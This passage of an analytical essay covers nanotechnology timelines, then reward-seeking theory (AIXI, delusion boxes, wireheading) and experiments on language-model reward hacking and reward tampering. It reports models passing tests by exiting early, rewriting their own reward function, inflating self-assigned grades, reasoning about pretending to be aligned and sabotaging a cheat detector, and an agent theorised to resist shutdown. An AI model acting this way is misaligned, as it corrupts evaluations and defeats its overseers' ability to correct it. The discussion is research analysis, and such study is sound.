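Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that a mind a thousand times faster would not develop technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

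The same reasoning can be put as a formula:

T = W / s + R × t

The total time is T = W/s + Rt, where W is the thinking time required at human speed, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, R is the number of experimental rounds that must be done in sequence, and t is the length of a round. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences running on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, ten years of thought would take less than nine hours, and the total would depend almost entirely on the experiments. If each round took two weeks, ten rounds would take 20 weeks, a hundred nearly four years, and a thousand about 38 years. Those who expect nanotechnology within months of superintelligence and those who expect it after decades are in effect disagreeing about R and t, and *Nanosystems* gives neither number.

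Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways an AI could reduce both numbers. It could find the answer in old data, run many experiments at once, invent faster tests or build a device that works whichever of its theories is true. They cite Einstein's general theory of relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new data. The wait was actually about three and a half years, from November 1915, when Einstein completed the theory, to May 1919, when astronomers tested it during an eclipse. Their main point is still correct, because the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit and a good reasoner could have been confident in it before the eclipse.

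Molecular machines pose a different problem, because physicists already have the right equations for molecules but can solve them exactly only for very small molecules. Einstein had to find the right equations, and could then calculate Mercury's orbit by hand.

### Why exact calculation fails

Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on where all the others are. The quantum state of a molecule therefore has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of its electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so if a computer allows K values for each coordinate, the state of N electrons consists of K³ᴺ numbers.

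With ten values per coordinate, as in Rintamaki's example, describing a single electron takes a thousand numbers, and each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. The ten electrons in a water molecule take 10³⁰ numbers. One pair of sodium and chlorine ions has 28 electrons, which take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The repeating unit of table salt has four such pairs, with 112 electrons. Chemists have better ways to describe the electrons than a grid, but the same difficulty still arises for larger molecules. For the 30 outer electrons of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with six hydrogens, a modest calculation of this kind involves about 10³⁶ arrangements.

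Approximate methods grow much more slowly. In density functional theory, the method Drexler relied on for reactions, a computer tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement. In its simplest form, the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Suppose that such a calculation takes one minute for 100 electrons, and that a more accurate method, whose time grows with the fourth power, takes 100 minutes:

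| Electrons | Numbers in the exact state | Density functional method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰⁰ | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A protein with 300 amino acids has about 17,000 electrons, not counting the water around it. A computer a million times faster would cut the 19,000 years to a week, but it would let the exact calculation include only two more electrons.

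A superintelligence could not overcome this by running the same calculation on better hardware. But it might find better approximations, as people have done for decades, and it could choose molecules that are easy to predict, as Drexler did. Nobody has shown that every useful molecular machine is hard to calculate, or that a complete and useful set of parts is easy to calculate.

### How AlphaFold avoided the problem

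AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins without calculating what their electrons do. It works in four main steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species.
2. It looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together. Such positions probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one would require a matching change at the other.
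3. It combines these clues into estimates of how all the parts of the chain lie relative to one another, and places the atoms in space.
4. It feeds the predicted shape back in and repeats the process to improve it.

In a blind test in 2020, competitors used only the sequences of proteins to predict shapes that experimenters had recently measured. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, compared with 0.28 for the next best method. The critics Yudkowsky recalls were wrong because they assumed that nobody could predict a protein's shape without simulating the physics of folding.

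However, AlphaFold's ability to replace new measurements depended on a huge number of earlier experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. At 100,000 dollars each, a common rough estimate, those measurements cost about 17 billion dollars. The related proteins from other species are also a record of trials, because the ones that worked badly tended to disappear. There is no comparable set of measurements or evolutionary record for machines made of diamond.

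AlphaFold also left much for experimenters to do. It predicts a protein's shape, but an engineer needs to know what the protein does, how fast it works and what else it sticks to. Many proteins switch between several shapes or have parts with no fixed shape. The original system was also poor at predicting whether changing a single amino acid would make a protein lose its shape.

Calculations can supply some of the missing data. In 2025 Meta and its collaborators released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Networks trained on it give similar answers thousands of times faster, but they reproduce the errors of the method used to generate the data. The same year, Microsoft researchers used highly accurate calculations on small molecules to train a better version of density functional theory itself, and reached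 errors of about one kilocalorie per mole for the energies that hold small molecules together.

This is evidence that thought can replace some tests, since the improvement came from computation and not from new laboratory work. An error of one kilocalorie per mole, about 1.7 k_B·T at room temperature, changes the predicted ratio between two competing outcomes about fivefold. That is accurate enough to choose between most reactions. It would barely have been enough for the Ottawa tool, whose two competing bonds differed by only 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the calculation. To predict an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, a designer would need much greater accuracy or a large margin.

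### Designing things that work

A design for a new protein is harder to check than a prediction of an existing protein's shape, because nobody knows whether the design works until somebody makes the protein. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published enzymes it had designed from scratch with the help of AI. The measured shapes of the best ones matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres. The group had to make and test hundreds of candidates over several rounds, and only a minority were active.

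In June 2025 the American company Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 system had designed antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. It produced up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. About 16 per cent of them worked, whereas earlier computational methods had often succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Designing and testing the Chai-2 antibodies took under two weeks in total.

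If each design had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts per target would produce at least one success for 97 per cent of the targets. The company found one for only half, so its failures tended to cluster on particular targets, presumably because the system modelled some targets well and others badly. Running many tests at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, helps less when the guesses share a mistake. The failures can reveal the mistake, but the AI then needs another round of tests to correct it.

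Designing materials has proved harder. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a system that proposes crystals with requested properties. They requested a material with a stiffness under compression of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators in China made one of its suggestions and measured 169. This was reasonably close, but the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed together instead of occupying separate positions as designed. A later analysis argued that the product was a compound known since 1972 and included in the system's training data.

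Automated laboratories can both make and correct such mistakes faster. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the software had misread the results.

By 2026 AI could also plan the experiments. That February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a trial in which GPT-5 chose recipes for making a protein outside living cells and Ginkgo's robots tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein had fallen by 40 per cent. The small number of rounds supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the AI could learn from thousands of tests at once. But it was improving a process that people already knew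 how to run, in a laboratory whose robots could already handle the ingredients.

These cases do not show how many rounds a superintelligence would need. One firm limit, mentioned in *AGI Ruin*, is that a single bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over competing hypotheses. Twenty yes-or-no results can therefore pick out one possibility among about a million equally likely ones. The 36,000 tests in the Ginkgo trial could in principle distinguish far more possibilities than any scientist could list. Information theory thus does not rule out a mind that learns nanotechnology from very few experiments, but it does not show that such a mind can exist or that its experiments would be quick.

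### Putting a bound on speed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes using exploratory engineering to answer this question. An analyst would choose a specific technology, state the number, capability and speed of the AIs and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs no better than the top human experts could develop it within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, so the analyst would not have to imagine how a superintelligence thinks.

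This is the right form for a lower bound on speed, and it would be much more useful than another argument about what a sufficiently clever mind could do. But the research is hard to estimate, because no physical law gives the number of failed experiments between the first carbon atoms on silicon and the first working gear, whereas physical laws do constrain the strength of a strut. An analyst could allow a margin by assuming ten times as many failures as seem likely, but the margin would mean little if the first guess had no basis.

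Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis that clearly fits its proposal. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. He could start from existing solar panels and from factories whose owners know what is needed to make a panel.

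## Can the method predict how an artificial mind will behave?

An analyst who calculates how fast robots could build solar power stations assumes that the AI directing them will have that goal. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (*Communications of the ACM*, September 2014), Muehlhauser and Hibbard tried to work out what an advanced AI would do, and they called this exploratory engineering too.

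Muehlhauser and Hibbard write that safety engineers mostly test a system or prove things about its code, and that both methods need a system that already exists. They propose reasoning from the form of whole classes of agents, which can be done before a system is built. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Their precedent dates from 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson used abstract models to identify the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson's models gave security researchers something to work on, whether or not anyone built from them. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Hibbard claim only that their AI models could reveal problems early, even if the models never lead to a useful machine.

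### An agent in one line

The model they chose comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts itself to get more. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best possible learner of this kind would do if it began with no knowledge of its surroundings. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the answer, which he calls AIXI, in one line:

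aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The symbols mean:

- k is the present step, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is what it then observes, such as a camera image, and rₖ is the reward.
- q is a computer program that might describe the agent's entire environment.
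- U is a universal computer. It runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
- Σ averages over what might happen, "max" assumes the best choice at every later step, and "arg max" picks the action that gives the highest total.

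Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer, so the agent gives it a probability of 80 per cent. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever, and the longer one gives 1 for the right lever, the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so the agent pulls left. If no reward comes, the shorter program no longer fits and the agent discards it.

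No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever produce the matching output. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but could not determine when they had settled.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering and rely on finite versions, for which they say the same results hold. A finite version can still be impractical. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests searching only programs no longer than the agent's history. After 100 steps, that allows about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, and Drexler's sugar-cube computer would need 80 years to test them at one program per instruction. A much rougher approximation has learned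 to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept that AIXI may be a poor route to human-level AI, but they value it because it is specified completely enough for people to prove things about it.

### The delusion box

In the 1950s, experimenters let rats press a lever that sent current into the reward circuits of their own brains. The rats kept pressing it and neglected to eat. Researchers call the equivalent behaviour in a machine wireheading. The agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. According to *Delusion Box*, a short encyclopaedia entry, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would seize its reward channel. Ring and Orseau analysed the idea mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

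In this setup, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. Each action has two parts. One acts on the world as usual, and the other is a small program that controls how the box alters what the agent observes next. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to there being one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from acting honestly. Then, per step:

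- trying to use the box is worth at least p × 1;
- acting honestly is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1.

The first is certain to be larger once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). For example, an agent that earns 0.6 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that one exists. At 80 per cent, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68. A more successful agent, earning 0.9, might not use the box until it was 91 per cent sure.

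These figures are deliberately weighted against looking for the box, which leaves a margin of the sort Drexler used. They assume that the agent gets nothing if it looks for a box that isn't there, and a perfect reward if it works honestly in a world without one. An agent with a long life ahead would probably risk a step or two on a test much earlier.

Ring and Orseau examined three other kinds of agent. An agent that seeks a goal will make the box show that it has reached the goal, if that is quicker than reaching it. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it can learn nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", which Hibbard points out are not complete proofs. But the arguments don't depend on AIXI's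 particular way of weighing programs, so they cover a broad class of agents.

The paper's other main result concerns agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because once it has the box, only damage to itself can lower its reward. Unlike the rats, it can still receive accurate information about the world alongside the faked reward, so it can watch for threats. This wireheading machine would therefore have a reason to stop anybody from switching it off, though people might expect it to be idle and harmless.

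In 2012 Hutter asked whether a robot with AIXI for a brain would take "drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and lose its future reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. The two answers are compatible because Hutter assumed that the hack would be fatal, as it nearly was for the rats, while Ring and Orseau assumed a box that does no harm. The agent's equation is the same in both cases, so predicting its behaviour also requires knowing what its surroundings allow.

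### Agents that would leave the box alone

Daniel Dewey, another researcher whom Muehlhauser and Hibbard discuss, argued in 2011 that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever produces their rewards. If people hand out the rewards, the agent will try to replace them with something more dependable. He proposed a different kind of agent, a value learner, which is uncertain about what it should want. It scores a history h as

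value(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Each U is a candidate utility function, a rule for scoring how good a history is, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given what has happened. Suppose a household robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to its owner wanting tea and 30 per cent to coffee, and that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea without asking is then worth 0.7. If asking first reduces the value by 0.05, asking is worth 0.95, so the robot asks. Faking a picture of a satisfied owner is worth nothing, because the owner has neither drink.

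The outcome then depends on P(U | h), which the designers must supply. If their rule took every "thank you" in the robot's history as proof that the owner wanted whatever was on the tray, the robot could satisfy the rule by playing a recording. Everitt and Hutter (2016) later addressed this weakness in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the reward a person gives from the reward the agent observes after it has had a chance to interfere. An agent that sets its sensor to always read 1 learns nothing about what the person thinks. Their agent uses rewards as evidence about the right utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to corrupt that evidence.

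Hibbard's solution makes the agent's score depend on the state of the world in its model, not on what it sees. His toy world has three switches, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it scores a point whenever its action matches r. Since r always copies the previous position of s, an agent that keeps watching is always right. The agent also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees. If it used the box, it would have to work out the switches from memory, and at every step there is a 1 per cent chance that s does something unexpected. After 100 steps without seeing the switches, it would be right only about two-thirds of the time, so using the box would lower its score.

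Muehlhauser and Hibbard list three conditions for this to work:

1. The agent has some knowledge of its environment in advance, and the environment is partly random.
2. It has a utility function instead of a reward.
3. The utility function refers to the agent's own internal model of the world.

Randomness matters because in a perfectly regular world the agent could learn the rules and then stop observing it. Advance knowledge is needed because somebody has to specify the agent's goals before it has a model of the world. Hibbard's example, a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", requires an algorithm that finds John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent has learned. He assumes that such an algorithm exists, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large neural network, whose model of the world is spread over billions of numbers. He also says that he has shown his result by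 two examples, without a general proof.

### What carries over from Drexler's method

A prediction about behaviour resembles an upper bound, because it has to hold for every system that people might build. Ring and Orseau avoid this difficulty by reasoning from a definition, so their argument covers every agent that maximises its observed reward. But someone still has to show that a future AI will be such an agent, and a theorem about reward maximisers cannot show this.

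Using ideal agents causes a less obvious problem. Drexler could assume weak materials and high friction, knowing that a better machine would only exceed his figures. Using AIXI makes the opposite kind of assumption, because AIXI reasons better than any machine could. A weaker agent also wouldn't simply do less of what AIXI does. It might never discover the delusion box, or it might be trapped by one that an ideal agent would hardly use.

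The second possibility has happened in an experiment. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small neural networks to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. Each agent earned reward for finishing the task and for any fall in its three artificial "needs". In some runs, it could press a button that reset all three needs to zero. The needs began at a combined level of 0.75, and the agent lost as much reward when they later rose as it would gain by reducing them again, so it could earn at most 0.75 in total from its needs, however often it pressed the button.

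Finishing the task was worth much more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that a route that included one or two presses and solved the task always earned at least 1.46. An ideal agent would therefore press the button once or twice and finish the task. The trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents with the button ended up choosing their actions almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run of the first game.

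These networks were tiny and saw only part of the grid, whereas the calculation assumed that everything was visible. Even so, a safety engineer who reasoned from the ideal agent would have approved the button.

### Does training on reward make a reward seeker?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, attacked the premise itself in a 2022 essay. He argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained system tries to obtain. The point is easiest to see in the update rule of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning:

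Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and Δθ for the change to them. In situation s, the network takes action a with probability π(a | s), and the last term is the direction of change in θ that would make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is an average of recent rewards, and α is a small constant. Reward appears only as a multiplier that sets how strongly training reinforces what the network has just done. The network need not receive R as an input, predict it or want it.

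Turner imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. During training, the robot's network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to care about button presses, and then less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that wanted clean floors would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone.

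Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run to the right. Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their chief aim.

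He accepts that AIXI would wirehead but denies that real training produces anything like AIXI as systems improve. If he is right, Ring and Orseau's result is correct but doesn't apply to most trained systems.

Some critics object that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer known as Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of them. Turner had written mainly about methods such as REINFORCE, which only adjust a system's habits. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, also searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, so it chooses actions for their expected reward. But AlphaZero can consider only what happens on the chessboard. To tamper with its reward, a system would have to both plan for reward and know about the machinery outside the game that supplies it.

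Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how a system might learn this. They compare it to a bear that a trainer rewards with fish. An AI that could not tamper during training could later reason about its past and conclude that its rewards had always come from a particular mechanism. It might then aim at that mechanism. This is possible, but the same history also fits the conclusion that the rewards were for good work, and the argument does not show which conclusion a trained system would adopt.

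Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022 because of how language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained. They learn to continue text before any reinforcement learning begins. That text includes discussions of reward and of AIs that pursue it, so thoughts about reward may already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

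### Cheating in language models

Experimenters usually distinguish two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. Wireheading is the most direct kind of reward tampering. Models often engage in reward hacking, whereas the theory of the delusion box is about reward tampering.

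In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking. Its researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests could run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because such cheats worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave outside these tasks. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about pretending to be well-behaved. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

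The theory of reward maximisers predicted the cheating but not the sabotage, which earned the model no reward. It also does not explain why the remedy worked. During training, the researchers added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The instruction changed no rewards, so an ideal reward maximiser would have had no reason to act differently. The researchers propose that the model associates cheating with being a bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. Nothing in AIXI's formula corresponds to such a character. The study does not show how common the effect is in ordinary training, since the researchers supplied the cheats and picked the vulnerable tasks.

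Other evaluations make cheating easy to recognise. ImpossibleBench, described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score proves that it cheated. This doesn't establish that the agent desired reward, because a model that took "make the tests pass" to be its real assignment would get the same score.

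Tampering is rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Further training against gaming reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally, according to the review. The low rate fits Turner's view better than Ring and Orseau's, since a reward maximiser that could see how to rewrite its reward would do so nearly every time.

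Tampering becomes common when the means to do it are always available. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. This is a delusion box that the agent is certain to have, so the theory predicts that it will always give itself full marks. In a second condition, the model graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

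The theory's prediction was nearly right. When the Llama model set its own reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. When the reward came from outside and the model did not grade itself, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Part of the inflation was overconfidence, because the model's grades still exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 when they had no effect on reward. The gap was 0.92 when the grades were the reward, so control of the reward accounts for about 0.37 of it.

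Turner's account predicts the same result. Each time the model happened to write a high grade, the update rule made high grades more likely, and after a few hundred rounds it wrote them habitually. The model need not have understood that the grade was a reward. The other model, Mistral, also inflated its own grades but still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right. A pure reward maximiser would have no reason either to do the sums or to avoid them.

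### The same behaviour for different reasons

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of classic safety tests. Each test has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts gave the models the grid and the list of possible moves, but did not explain the aim, the rewards or the safety rules.

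One game closely resembles the delusion box. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. Another game has a boat course marked with arrows, and a third has a square that switches the agent off.

| Game | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | Results fit some use of the fake view |
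| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | Stepped on and off one arrow |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | Completed laps |
| Off switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 | Walked into the switch |

GPT-5-mini's results in the tomato game look like wireheading, but its visible reward fell short of what an agent that fully exploited the fake view would have earned, which is close to the maximum of about 55. In the boat race, the same model's trick earned less than half the visible reward that the other model got by racing properly, so a reward maximiser that understood the game would have raced. Good behaviour was also sometimes misleading. The Qwen model scored well on the off-switch test because it mistook the switch for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the object up.

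Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between visible reward and hidden score widened. They attribute this to poor exploration, because the models already knew enough to find a fairly rewarding habit quickly and then stopped looking for anything better. AIXI, the theory's ideal agent, would not make that mistake, at least in so simple a world. The models therefore showed the kind of failure described in the theory, but for a different reason.

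Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that a model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a test for this motive. Copies of a model are trained on documents that give them opposite beliefs about what earns reward, to see whether their behaviour follows those beliefs. If it does, and nothing else differs between the copies, the model is responding to what it thinks will earn reward. Turner's cleaning robot, by contrast, would keep putting rubbish in the bin under either belief.

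*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports signs of reward-seeking in existing models. The tests used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. On tasks designed to bring the behaviour out, these versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Some opened and read the grading script. Models may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. In about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this.

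This is much closer to what the theory describes than the habits of Africa and Ting's small models are, because o3 was reasoning about the source of its scores. According to a passage quoted in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, that reasoning became more common during training for ability, before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls such reasoning "metagaming".

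It did not lead to the broader misbehaviour that Anthropic saw. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes the metagaming researchers, who ran some of Anthropic's tests on versions of o3 from its training and found nothing misaligned. They also found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout that stretch of training, so o3 may never have had the kind of training that corrupted Anthropic's model.

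A model that pursues reward can also be wrong about what earns it. OpenAI gives the example of a safety test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may realise that it is being tested but conclude that the testers want obedience. Ring and Orseau's agent learns what earns reward by trial and error, so it cannot stay wrong for long. A language model in a single test has to guess. To predict its behaviour, even an analyst who was certain that it wanted reward would have to know what it thought the graders would reward.

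Even then, the analyst would not know why the model wanted reward. One model might value a high score in itself, while another might want one only because it expects this to protect its present goals. Both would study the grader during training, but they could behave very differently once nobody was grading them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to distinguish these motives in a version of o3 from late in its training. The model responded to almost any question by speculating at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and the transcripts could support nearly any interpretation.

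## Can anyone bound what a learned system will be able to do?

An analyst who had established a learned system's goals would still need to know what it could do to achieve them. In 2010 Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher at Oxford, surveyed mathematical models of rapid technological growth and found hardly any that dealt with machines smarter than people. He thought this gap might be the hardest to fill, because doing so seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates".

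Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Sandberg and describes a case where someone had such a bound. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1, making the reaction self-sustaining, between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. In the test k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

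The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late. If k had been about 0.6 per cent higher, the reaction would not have depended on them, and the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who kept adding bricks and relied on extending the graph would have had no warning. Fermi could avoid the danger because he understood the atoms in his pile. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a comparable understanding of how much an AI gains from more computing power or better algorithms.

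### Testing the conditions

Sound exploratory engineering begins with a mature law. In one sense learned systems have one, since engineers know exactly what a neural network computes. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. But engineers have no law that predicts a network's abilities from its weights, as the spring formula predicts an arm's jitter from its stiffness. Nobody can calculate from a large network's weights whether it could find a flaw in a bank's software, so people have to run the network to see.

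Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fill this gap. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team originally aimed to split networks into understandable components and explain how these interact to produce behaviour. Drexler built up his factory design from bearings and arms in much the same way. But a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and the team has turned towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

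Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, and believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Many neurons in early image networks seemed to have several unrelated jobs, such as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead attributes the apparent mixing to flaws in one network's architecture and weak tools for examining it. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, almost every neuron in the last layer became easy to interpret.

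He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could draw up a parts list for a finished network, which would be a large step forward. But Drexler also needed to know how much load each part could bear and how the parts would behave together. Nobody has the equivalent knowledge for neurons, and researchers can't inspect the neurons of a network that hasn't been trained yet.

The next condition is a specification detailed enough to calculate from. The makers of a learned system specify only its structure and training, and the resulting weights also depend on random starting values and the order of the data. The specification does set a few firm upper bounds. For example, a network with a trillion 16-bit weights can store at most two terabytes, so it cannot memorise ten terabytes of random numbers. This limit does little to help us judge danger, because nobody knows how little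 storage a superhuman scientist would need.

Drexler could also choose designs that were easy to analyse. An engineer can do the same with a tiny network, setting its weights by hand to add two numbers and then proving that it always adds them correctly. That proof gives a valid lower bound on what networks can do. But people train networks for tasks they don't know how to program by hand, so the systems that are easy to analyse tend to lack interesting abilities.

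Finally, a design needs a margin. An engineer can give a strut one because its strength and its load have the same units. An analyst who wants to be sure that a future model will be able to design working enzymes might assume ten times more training than seems necessary, but if the model lacks laboratory data, even a thousand times more might not help. A safety engineer who wants to be sure that the model will be *unable* to do something needs a margin in the opposite direction, and has no better idea how large it should be.

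None of the conditions holds for a capable system that nobody has trained yet, so claims about what it could do need another kind of evidence.

### The brain as a lower bound

The simplest substitute is the existence proof Drexler used in 1986, the human brain. Yudkowsky argues that a machine with the mathematician John von Neumann's abilities must be physically possible, because von Neumann existed. The brain is an especially good example for learned systems because it also acquires many of its abilities from experience, and nobody can determine what they are by examining its synapses.

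This is a lower bound on what some physical system can do. It doesn't show that a given training run will reach human level, because the network may have the wrong structure or be trained on the wrong data.

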